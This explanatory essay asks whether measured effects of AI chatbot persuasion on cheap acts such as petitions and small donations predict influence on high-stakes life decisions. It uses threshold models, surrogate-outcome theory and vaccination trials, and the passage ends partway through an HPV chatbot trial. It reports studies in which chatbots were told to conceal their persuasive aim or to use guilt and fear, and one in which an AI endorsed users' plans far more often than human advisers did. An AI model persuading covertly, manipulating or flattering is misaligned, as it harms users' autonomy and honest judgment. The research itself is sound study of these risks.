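# Does AI influence scale from small nudges to high-stakes life decisions?

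## What is being asked, and what counts as a small or a large act?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people think or do. Researchers usually study it by paying people to chat with a persuasive chatbot for several minutes and comparing them with people who had some other conversation. The effects can be large. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that such a chat made British adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give away part of a £1 bonus.

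Fears about AI influence concern larger acts, such as stopping medical treatment, emptying a pension, leaving a partner or a job, joining an extremist movement or hurting somebody. Signatures and pennies are at best surrogate outcomes for these, meaning easily measured results that stand in for the ones that matter. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as "relatively low-cost" and leave open whether the effects would extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination or dieting.

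### Terms

An attitude is how favourably a person views something, usually recorded as a number on a survey scale. An intention is what the person says they will do, and behaviour is what they then do. Someone can think well of the flu vaccine, tell a nurse they will come in October, and never turn up. The gap between intention and behaviour can be wide even among committed people. The sociologist McAdam studied applications to Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi. Of the 961 applicants in his data, 720 went and 241, about a quarter, were "no shows".

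A small act involves little money, time, effort or risk and is easy to undo. A large act involves a lot of at least one of these or is hard to undo.

Influence also comes in several forms. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. Persuasion is trying to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, as when a friend explains why fruit would be better for you. Mobilisation is political scientists' term for trying to get people who already agree to act. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The friend would be manipulating you if they invented a health scare. Coercion removes an option, for example by forcibly taking the cake off the menu.

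Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make much the same distinctions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their goals and the evidence has to hold up when the listener examines it.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Theories that require the influence to be hidden explain gaslighting well but have trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices. Philosophers also disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can cite a 90% survival rate or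 a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to consent when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to choose some wording. *The Ethics of Manipulation* answers that some bumping is unavoidable in a crowded subway car, but that this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a job rival out the door.

Whether the AI experiments count as manipulation depends on the definition. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. All of those conversations were manipulative if a hidden aim is enough, including any that contained only true statements, but many were not if manipulation requires falsehood or bypassing a person's reasoning.

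A large effect does not prove manipulation either. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to use tactics such as guilt and fear, and gave another version only the goal. On public policy topics, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The two versions often did about equally well at changing beliefs and behaviour.

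### Cost and stakes

Money is the easiest resource to count, but acts also take other resources. Rosenstone and Hansen, in *Mobilization, Participation, and Democracy in America*, point out that campaign work takes time, a donation takes money and a letter takes skill with words. The same act can therefore be easy for one person and hard for another. A retired teacher may find it easier to write ten letters than to give £50.

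Acts also differ in risk, which *High- and Low-Risk Activism* (Gundelach and Toubøl, 2019), following McAdam, defines as the dangers a person expects from an activity, "whether legal, social, physical, financial, and so forth". Risk is different from the time an act takes, because the time is always spent but a danger such as arrest may never happen. Social risk is easy to overlook. Leaving a religion can be free and legal, yet a person may lose their family over it. It also matters whether an act can be undone. A signature is soon forgotten, but someone who quits a job and regrets it may find that the employer has already filled it.

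These dimensions do not always rise and fall together, and the same kind of act can cost very different amounts. Donating to refugees in Denmark could mean giving a few euros or, in rare cases, thousands, which is partly why Gundelach and Toubøl sorted activities by risk and left cost aside. In their survey of 2,283 people in the Danish refugee solidarity movement, fewer people had taken part in the riskier activities. While 81% had liked or shared Facebook posts and 50% had signed petitions, 5% had taken part in civil disobedience and 2% had hidden refugees from the authorities. The respondents were recruited through Facebook and most were already active in the cause, so the share of the general public who would hide a refugee is surely far smaller.

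Stakes, meaning how much depends on the outcome, are a separate matter. Voting, for example, takes most Americans little time. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports that only 11% of Election Day voters and 15% of early voters waited more than half an hour. The election determines who governs the country, but a single ballot almost never changes the result. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that one vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of settling the 2008 presidential election, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to count.

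According to economists' "low-cost theory of voting", a voter who will almost certainly not tip the result gives up very little by voting on principle, even for a policy that would leave them poorer. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (Momsen and Ohndorf, 2022) tested this with real payments and real contributions to carbon offsets. As the theory predicts, people voting in groups of eleven made fewer selfish choices than people voting in groups of three, but the difference disappeared once participants could avoid learning what their choice did for the climate. Swinging an election requires only an act with low personal stakes from each voter, which makes elections closer to the petition experiments than their importance suggests, although party loyalty can make even such an act hard to influence.

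Private life also has easy acts with grave consequences. Skipping a heart tablet takes no money, time or effort, and moving a life's savings may take a few taps on a phone. The main protection is people's belief that these acts are dangerous. In experiments, AI conversations have shifted people's beliefs, though mainly about public policy and seldom about their own hearts. Running a marathon, by contrast, takes months of training, but little depends on the result.

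### Reading an effect size

To measure what a conversation changed, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, so they randomly assign people to the conversation or to a control group. The effect is the difference between the groups. The base rate is the share of people who would act without any push. People at the margin are so close to acting that a small push can decide whether they do.

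The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group received. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards with one-sided arguments, so their figures measure how much more a chatbot influences people than something like a leaflet does. This is a harder test, so a small effect does not mean that the chatbot had no influence.

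A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 30% to 50% is 20 points. Researchers use the unit to measure different things. The 19.7 points for petitions mean about 20 more signatures for every hundred participants. In the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI raised giving by 21.3 points over the control group. This means the average participant gave about 21p more of the £1, not that 21 more people in every hundred donated. In studies of opinion, the points are often steps along a scale from 0 to 100.

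Other studies report odds ratios. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a ChatGPT model, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI endorsed the person's plans in 87% of chats and human advisers did so in 47%, a gap of 40 points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 87% is about 6.7 to 1 and 47% is about 0.9 to 1. The ratio of the two is roughly 7.5, close to the 7.37 that Maier and colleagues report, although the AI was less than twice as likely as a human adviser to endorse the plans. The same odds ratio can also mean different changes in percentage points, depending on how common an act is. A ratio of 2 raises a base rate of 50% to 67%,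 but a base rate of 1% only to about 2%.

The standardised difference, written d, divides an effect by the spread of the scores, which lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Participants in the lottery study found the AI's advice more convincing than the human advice by d = 0.91. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rating of the AI's advice was higher than about 82% of the ratings of the human advice.

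The advice had no detectable effect on donations. People set aside £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that people can find an adviser highly convincing without acting detectably differently. The study is weak evidence about what an AI instructed to persuade could do, because nobody had told this one to push for a donation, and when it suggested a sum, the sum was on average within a pound of what human advisers suggested.

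### Three meanings of "scale"

The question whether AI influence "scales" runs together three questions, and an answer to one does not answer the others. (How many people a message gets to, and how many of them attend to it, is a separate matter, usually called reach.)

One question is whether the same push has as much effect on an act that demands a lot of someone as on one that demands little. If a seven-minute chat leads to twenty extra signatures per hundred people, a similar chat about resigning might lead to twenty extra resignations, or one, or none.

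Another question is whether the techniques that work best on small acts also work best on large ones. The petition study gives some reason for doubt, because Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how well an approach changed opinions and how well it produced signatures. Packing the chat with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. A large act is a bigger step than signing a petition, so the ranking may not hold there either.

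A small act can also lead to escalation by making the same person readier for a large one. McAdam argued that low-risk activism often does this by bringing people into a network of activists, leading them to see themselves as activists, and changing how they judge risks. Gundelach and Toubøl found that low-risk and high-risk participation were strongly associated in Denmark, and that a history of activism was one of the main factors associated with high-risk participation. Their survey cannot easily show whether the small acts changed people or whether the most committed would have done both anyway.

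These questions can have different answers. A chatbot might not persuade anyone to quit a job in one evening but still start a series of small steps that ends in a resignation. The same technique could also be the most effective at getting people to sign petitions and at getting them to resign, even if hardly anyone resigns.

### Why researchers test cheap acts

Akbulut and colleagues chose finance and health because the stakes there are high, but they also hold that researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in a study, which rules out the most direct experiment. Their participants divided a hypothetical £1,000 between two invented funds and then decided whether to stake a £1 bonus. In the health task, people chose between two fictitious supplements. These were small acts in high-stakes domains, so the health results do not yet show how AI influences real medical decisions.

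Cost is another obstacle. The fundraising experiment had 2,888 participants, so bonuses of £1 cost less than £3,000 in total. Bonuses of £1,000, large enough that giving them away would hurt, would have cost almost £2.9 million.

Rare acts are hard to study, even with money and permission. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 60%, but more than 23,000 in each to detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Much of what researchers know about AI and life decisions therefore comes from asking people afterwards. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

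## How would one push act on a cheap choice and a costly one?

Someone who mildly favours a cause may sign a petition for it after a friendly chat, but the same chat is unlikely to make them risk prison for it. A threshold model is the simplest way to express this. In the model, a person acts when their motivation exceeds a threshold, which is higher for acts that involve more effort or risk, and persuasion adds a fixed amount to motivation. Real decisions are more complicated, but we can use the model to calculate what a result on petitions would imply for rarer and more demanding acts, and to see which assumptions matter.

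### The threshold model

Nobody can observe everything that weighs on a person on a given day, so the model gives a probability of acting. Its most common form is the logistic one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − c)))

P is the probability that the person acts, m is their motivation, and c is the cost of the act in effort, risk and money. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When m equals c, the person has a 50% chance of acting. As c grows, P falls towards zero but never reaches it. Rearranging the formula gives m − c as the natural logarithm of the odds of acting, so adding a fixed amount to m multiplies the odds by the same number for every act.

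Some psychologists use this formula to measure attitudes. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare this to a maths test. More demanding acts reveal who cares more, just as harder problems reveal which students are better at maths.

An act can have a high cost even when it looks trivial. In *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014) discuss organ donation, where about 10% of people become donors if they have to opt in and about 90% if they have to opt out. They expect around 30% if everyone has to send back a card with a choice. They think the nudge changes c but not m. The formula gives the same result whether c falls or m rises by the same amount, because only the difference between them counts. An AI that drafts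 someone's resignation letter could therefore have as much influence as one that argues for resigning.

Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition without a chat, and 50% would sign after one. The 30% is invented, but the 20-point rise is about as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The odds of signing rise from 0.43 to 1, an odds ratio of 2.33, so the chat adds about 0.85 to m.

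If the same push acts on something that 1% of people would do anyway, the share rises to about 2.3%. For something that 1 in 10,000 would do, it rises to about 2.3 in 10,000. The share more than doubles in both cases, but for the rarer act the absolute increase is close to zero. A hundred chats produce 20 extra signatures, but it takes about 7,500 chats to produce one extra case of the rarest act.

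Even fairly ordinary political acts, such as joining a lawful demonstration, are much rarer than signing a petition. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, cites surveys from 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which 25–26% of people had signed a petition in the past year and 6–7% had joined a lawful demonstration. A push with an odds ratio of 2.33 would raise a base rate of 6.5% to about 14%, a gain of 7.5 points. The gain would be smaller for any one march, because a smaller share of people would join it to begin with.

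### The shape of the tail

The logistic curve is one possible assumption. Another is that motivation minus cost follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across people, and that everyone above zero acts. A push that raises the share of people who act from 30% to 50% then shifts everyone by 0.52 standard deviations. The same shift raises a share of 1% to about 3.6%, and 1 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000.

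A third possibility is a curve with far more extreme cases, such as the Cauchy distribution. On this curve, a push that adds 20 points to petition signing has almost no effect on rare acts.

| Share who act without the push | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |

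The logistic and normal curves give predictions that differ threefold for the rarest act. If a million people had the conversation, one curve would predict about 130 extra cases and the other about 600. But for an act that 10% of people would do anyway, the two predictions are less than two percentage points apart, and an experiment would need thousands of participants to distinguish them. Studying low-stakes acts therefore reveals very little about the rarest ones.

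Existing tests of the formula do not help much either. Kaiser and colleagues cite support from a pooled sample of 3,338 people, but that analysis covered only behaviours that 5% to 95% of people engage in. Quitting a job after one conversation, or attacking someone, would fall well below that range.

Which tail is realistic probably depends on why the few people who act do it, and a curve that fits resignations may not fit violence. If they are ordinary employees who are slightly more fed up than their colleagues, many others are close to quitting too, and a push could lead some of them to quit. If something extraordinary drives them, such as a psychotic illness or the murder of a relative, hardly anybody else is close to acting.

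### People at the margin

All three curves assume that the push moves everyone equally. But a chat could also produce 20 extra signatures per hundred people by persuading 20 who were about to sign and leaving the other 80 unchanged. The petition count would be the same, but the implications for a high-stakes decision would differ, because a push that persuades only people who are about to act can work only on those already close to making that decision.

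Even when a push moves everyone, most of the extra acts come from people near the threshold. In the logistic model, a small push of size d changes the probability of acting by roughly d × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability without the push. P × (1 − P) is 0.25 for someone with an even chance of acting and about 0.01 for someone with a 1% chance, so the same push changes the first person's probability about 25 times as much.

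Even a coin toss can affect a major life decision. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2021) recruited people who were struggling with a decision and had them toss a virtual coin. They made 22,500 tosses, according to *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People with an important decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change if the toss came out in favour of it. Levitt relied on what people later reported, and some may have wanted to look as if they had kept their word. Still, few people would expect a coin toss to have any effect on whether someone resigns, since it gives them no reason to.

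We can learn little from the result about people who are not already torn. If the volunteers would otherwise have split about evenly, 11 points corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 1.6. For an act with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same odds ratio would add about half a case per 10,000 people. Most of the volunteers were also less undecided than they thought. In an earlier version of the work, which the World Economic Forum (2016) described, Levitt estimated that the coin had swayed only 13% of them.

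In elections, the effect of a push also depends on who is near the threshold. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, re-analysed 11 field experiments and argued that campaigns mobilise only people who are close to indifferent about voting. Those people differ from one election to another. When interest is high, regular voters turn out anyway, and a campaign may be able to mobilise people who seldom vote.

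Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social pressure and voting*, tested a letter that tells people whether they and their neighbours voted in the past. The letter had a sizeable effect in a hotly contested election, especially on people who rarely voted, but the effect was smaller than in an earlier experiment in a quieter election. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, which re-analyses 240 field experiments, also describes weaker effects in high-profile elections, where campaigns compete for attention. Voting takes about the same time and effort in both kinds of election, so a push may have different effects even on equally demanding acts.

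The AI petition experiments fit fairly well with the idea that a push mainly moves people who were already close to acting. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chats changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the cause, and changed attitudes mostly among those who did not. Many of the supporters may have needed only a request and a link. In the case of joining an extremist group, the equivalent people would be those who already sympathise with it. They are few in most populations but may be common on a particular forum.

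### Why the push may change size

So far we have assumed that the push is the same for every act. There are good reasons to doubt this, but they don't all imply the same change in the push.

High-stakes decisions usually take longer, which gives the effect time to fade. If it halved every month, only an eighth of the original push would remain after three months. For an act that 1% of people would take anyway, that would raise the rate to 1.1%, instead of the 2.3% expected from the full push. But someone considering divorce may talk to a chatbot every evening for those three months, whereas the petition chats lasted about seven minutes.

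High-stakes decisions also involve other people. Someone can sign a petition without telling anyone, but a person who wants to sell the house will have to discuss it with their spouse. People deciding whether to join a protest also consider what strangers will do. Klandermans points out that those who expect a small turnout have little motivation to go, since a small protest is unlikely to achieve anything, and that by staying home they help make the turnout small. A chatbot that persuades one person at a time has to overcome this expectation in each conversation, while one that talks to a whole town might change the turnout people expect.

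Many large acts consist of several steps, and a person can drop out at any of them. The chance of completing the act is the product of the chances of passing each step:

P(act) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose that resigning takes five steps: deciding to look for another job, applying, getting an offer, talking it over at home and handing in notice. A chat raises the chance of the first step from 30% to 50%, and each later step has a 50% chance of following the one before. The share of people who resign then rises from 1.9% to 3.1%. The chat adds 20 percentage points to the first step but only 1.25 to resigning, although both are a relative increase of two-thirds.

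Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the people the chat prompted to start looking are as determined as those who would have started anyway. If the newcomers have only a 30% chance of passing each later step, fewer than one in a hundred of them would resign, and the total would rise from 1.9% to just 2.0%.

If the AI instead influences every step, raising the chance of each from 30% to 50%, the share who resign goes from 0.24% to 3.1%, about thirteen times as many. This is an extreme case, since a chatbot can't persuade an employer to make an offer. But people do consult the same assistant about whether to leave, how to write the application and what to tell their partner, and one-off experiments don't measure any influence that builds up this way.

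Different steps may also require different kinds of influence. Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, studied 2,100 actual and potential participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium and found that personal networks and motivation played distinct roles at different stages. An AI that is good at strengthening motivation may therefore have little effect at a stage where people need a friend to go with.

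### When a small outcome can stand in for a large one

Medical researchers have long tried to predict large outcomes from small ones. Measuring deaths in a cancer trial can take many years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. Such surrogate outcomes can be badly misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, believing this would prevent deaths. When researchers tested the drugs on more than 1,700 patients in the late 1980s, they found that the drugs increased mortality.

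In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the final outcome. In symbols, P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S), where Y is the final outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment.

A petition is a valid surrogate for joining a campaign group only if people who signed after an AI chat are as likely to join as people who signed without one, and the same holds among people who did not sign. This is hard to believe if the chat mostly adds half-hearted signatures. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that even when a surrogate meets this criterion, a treatment with no effect on it may still affect the outcome, so a chatbot that fails to win signatures could still do harm.

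The heart drugs are an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that this can happen even in a randomised trial, because an unmeasured factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. A pushy chatbot could produce the same pattern by getting a signature from someone who then resents the campaign and never helps it again.

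*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment must not make the outcome worse. A petition experiment can test whether the chat raises signing, but researchers would have to follow up with signers to learn whether the chat puts them off later action.

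Predicting who will act is different from predicting which intervention will work. Suppose that 10% of people who sign a petition later volunteer, compared with 1% of those who don't, so signing is a strong predictor of volunteering. If a chatbot raises signing from 30% to 50%, the 20 extra signers per hundred people would yield 1.8 extra volunteers if signing caused the whole 9-point difference. But if people sign and volunteer because they care about the cause, and the chatbot gets signatures without making anyone care more, there will be no extra volunteers.

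Online platforms have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Very active users tend to stay for a long time, partly because they have more free time, so making users more active will not necessarily make them stay. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it used to.

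Economists have tried to make surrogates more reliable by combining several of them. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) start with an experiment that measures only short-term results. They use a second dataset that includes long-term results to learn how the short-term results predict the long-term one. They then predict the long-term result for everyone in the experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and control groups. The method requires that treatment in the experiment is as good as random, that it affects the long-term result only through the short-term results, and that the short-term results predict the long-term one equally well in both datasets.

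Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have led to a prediction of 11.7 points. The surrogate index, which drew on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in three other Californian locations, gave an estimate of 6.1 points from the same six quarters, but only 1.1 points from one quarter of data.

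The result is impressive, but predicting long-term employment from short-term employment is much easier than predicting resignations from petition signatures. The nine-year average that the index had to predict even included the first six quarters. Athey and colleagues also had nine years of records from the other locations. A comparable index for AI persuasion would need data on people who had signed petitions and later made high-stakes commitments, and the link between signing and commitment would have to be the same for people whom a chatbot had persuaded to sign.

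Short-term results often predict long-term ones when the behaviour stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects seldom change direction over time, and cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

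The workshop participants also warned against applying a surrogate from one type of intervention to another, for example from notifications to the ranking of posts. A chat about a petition and a chat about a marriage differ even more. The participants mainly advised running at least a few long experiments, since even a handful can show whether a surrogate works. To test AI persuasion this way, researchers could follow both groups in a petition experiment for a year and count who volunteers, joins or gives a substantial sum. These acts require much more commitment than signing a petition, and studying them would be ethical.

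## Do changed intentions become changed behaviour?

Changing someone's mind achieves little if they then carry on as before. Psychologists have had reason to worry about this since 1934, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a Chinese couple. Anti-Chinese prejudice was strong, but only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants refused to serve them. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no, although the people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who served the couple.

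In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behaviour, on subjects including race, jobs and breastfeeding. Most of the correlations between the two were low, and some were close to zero. Others were as high as 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### Correlations and experiments

Researchers now usually ask about a specific act, such as exercising five times a week, instead of a general subject such as fitness. They ask both what people think of the act and whether they intend to do it. The results look better than Wicker's. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined meta-analyses covering hundreds of studies and found an average correlation with later behaviour of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a meta-analysis of 109 exercise studies, found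 almost the same figure for intentions, 0.41.

Even with these correlations, about 47% of people who intend to act do not, according to an estimate cited in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine*, a study from Hong Kong.

The correlations also overstate how much changing someone's intention would change their behaviour. Someone who has gone running every Sunday for ten years will intend to run next Sunday and probably will, but mostly out of habit. Persuading a non-runner to form the same intention would not give them the habit, the shoes or the running partner. Conner and Norman report that controlling for past behaviour reduces the correlation with later behaviour from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes. This correction may go too far, because researchers often measure past and future behaviour with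 the same questions, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Even so, without an experiment, we can't tell how much of the remaining correlation is causal.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and looked at what those people did next. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

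This average is the most useful single number for judging AI experiments that measure only intentions, but it probably overstates how much persuasion changes behaviour. Webb and Sheeran left out treatments that failed to change intentions, and some of those they included may have changed behaviour by other means, such as teaching a skill. The effect also varies a lot between kinds of behaviour, which the average doesn't show.

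Whether persuasion changes behaviour may depend on which attitude it changes. Conner and Norman distinguish between thinking that an act is good for you and expecting to enjoy it. In one meta-analysis they cite, expected enjoyment predicted changes in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.13, while beliefs about benefits hardly did (0.05). A chatbot that lists the health benefits of swimming may convince someone who hates cold water, yet not get them to swim. This fits the petition study, in which filling a chat with facts changed many people's minds but led few to sign.

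Researchers disagree about whether studies of persuasion have to measure behaviour. In *Reply to Dablander et al.*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) defend a study of climate messages that measured only intentions, because they see changing behaviour as a key goal but not the only valid one. That is reasonable for a first test of which messages motivate people. But a study of whether AI can get someone to stop taking their medication needs to measure what people do.

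### Does a high cost weaken attitudes?

The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer proposed the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that attitudes affect behaviour mainly when acting on them takes little money or effort. For example, they would expect people who worry about the climate to sort their rubbish but keep their cars. *Exploring the Differential Effect of Life Satisfaction* similarly states that people are more likely to act on their attitudes when they perceive the action as less burdensome.

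Kaiser and colleagues disagree. Their Campbell paradigm uses the threshold model's logistic formula, so caring more about the climate raises the odds of acting by the same factor whether the act is easy or hard.

Part of the dispute may come from how researchers measure the effect of an attitude. Suppose environmentalists' odds of acting are always four times those of indifferent people. If 50% of indifferent people recycle, 80% of environmentalists will. If 1% of indifferent people give up flying, 3.9% of environmentalists will. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 3, so someone who compares percentages will conclude that attitudes hardly matter for difficult acts, even though the ratio of the odds is the same in both cases.

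Experiments have not settled the question. *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo, 2019) reports an online experiment with real money and real consequences, in which environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when the cost was low. *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Sustainable Travel Behavior* (Taube, Kibbe and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite from three studies with 1,087 participants in total. In the first, drivers reported how often they switched off their engines at red lights and railway crossings, and the researchers compared cars that do this automatically with cars that don't. The other two studies looked at how people chose between cars and other transport, and whether drivers took a greener route when the navigation system suggested it.

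If the low-cost hypothesis were right, attitudes should have made more difference where the greener choice was easier. Taube and colleagues found no sign of this. They also tested whether any such difference was too small to matter. Averaged over the three studies, it was significantly smaller than what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. This is fairly strong evidence for the Campbell paradigm in everyday travel, but choices such as switching off an engine have much lower stakes than leaving a marriage.

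*The Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (Kaiser and Schultz, 2009) lists three rival models, in which the link between attitude and behaviour grows with difficulty, shrinks with it, or changes direction at some intermediate level. *The Level of Effort Required for Behaviour as a Moderator* (Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner, 1990) reports an experiment with 166 business students in which attitudes affected acts that took substantial effort only indirectly, through intentions. If so, liking an idea may be enough for an easy act, but a hard one also requires a decision.

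In the Campbell paradigm, researchers infer a person's attitude from what they do, and an act's difficulty from how few people do it, which can make the theory look circular. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of acts and then use it to predict a different set. This deals with the circularity, but it is little help in forecasting a new act, such as quitting a job because of a chatbot, because nobody can know how difficult the act is until enough people have had the chance to do it.

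This dispute matters most when millions of people have the same chat with an AI. If attitudes have little effect on whether people take a step as serious as resigning, there may be almost no extra resignations, but there could be thousands if the chat raises the odds of resigning by the same factor as the odds of signing a petition.

### Persuasion compared with easier access

Both theories treat difficulty as a powerful influence on behaviour, which suggests that making an act easier could work better than arguing for it. A 2024 review by the psychologist Dolores Albarracín and colleagues compared interventions by what they try to change. Conner and Norman report that, among factors within the individual, changing habits and attitudes towards the specific behaviour worked best, while giving people knowledge or changing their general beliefs did much less. Among factors in people's circumstances,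 social support and better access ranked highest.

Research on vaccination has found something similar. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination* reviewed 34 studies of efforts to get parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. Twenty-nine of these efforts tried to change what parents knew or thought. Of the 34 studies, 16 found an improvement in vaccination, 12 found none and six had mixed results.

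Simple reminders have small but reliable effects. The behavioural scientist Katy Milkman and colleagues run "megastudies", which test many interventions at once. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), they sent Walmart pharmacy customers one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination. The reminders raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, and the most effective ones told people that a flu shot was waiting for them.

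Behaviour that people have to repeat is harder to change. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of a gym chain. Almost half of the programmes increased gym visits while they ran, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Someone who wants to influence a single act, such as a vaccination or a bank transfer, doesn't need the effect to last.

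A chatbot can also increase vaccination without arguing for it. Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024), in *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, tested a WhatsApp service on 249,705 people who were due another dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Users picked answers from a menu. The chatbot told them they were eligible, found the nearest clinic, asked them to choose a day, and reminded them the evening before. Within four weeks, about 2.3% of the chatbot group had received the dose, compared with 0.7% of the control group. A single reminder message was about a third as effective as the chatbot.

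The chatbot raised the vaccination rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but more than tripled the odds of vaccination. That is a larger relative effect than an increase in petition signing from 30% to 50%, even though getting vaccinated requires a trip to a clinic. Brown and colleagues excluded people who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine, so most participants presumably had no strong objection to another dose. We therefore can't infer from this result how a chatbot would affect people who are opposed.

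### Trials of vaccination chatbots

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether a persuasive AI chat changes both intentions and behaviour. The study included 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether their children had had it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

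Two groups of parents chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given their main reason for not vaccinating and tried to change their minds. It wrote to one group in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and to the other in short conversational messages. A third group read official health leaflets for at least three minutes, and a fourth received nothing.

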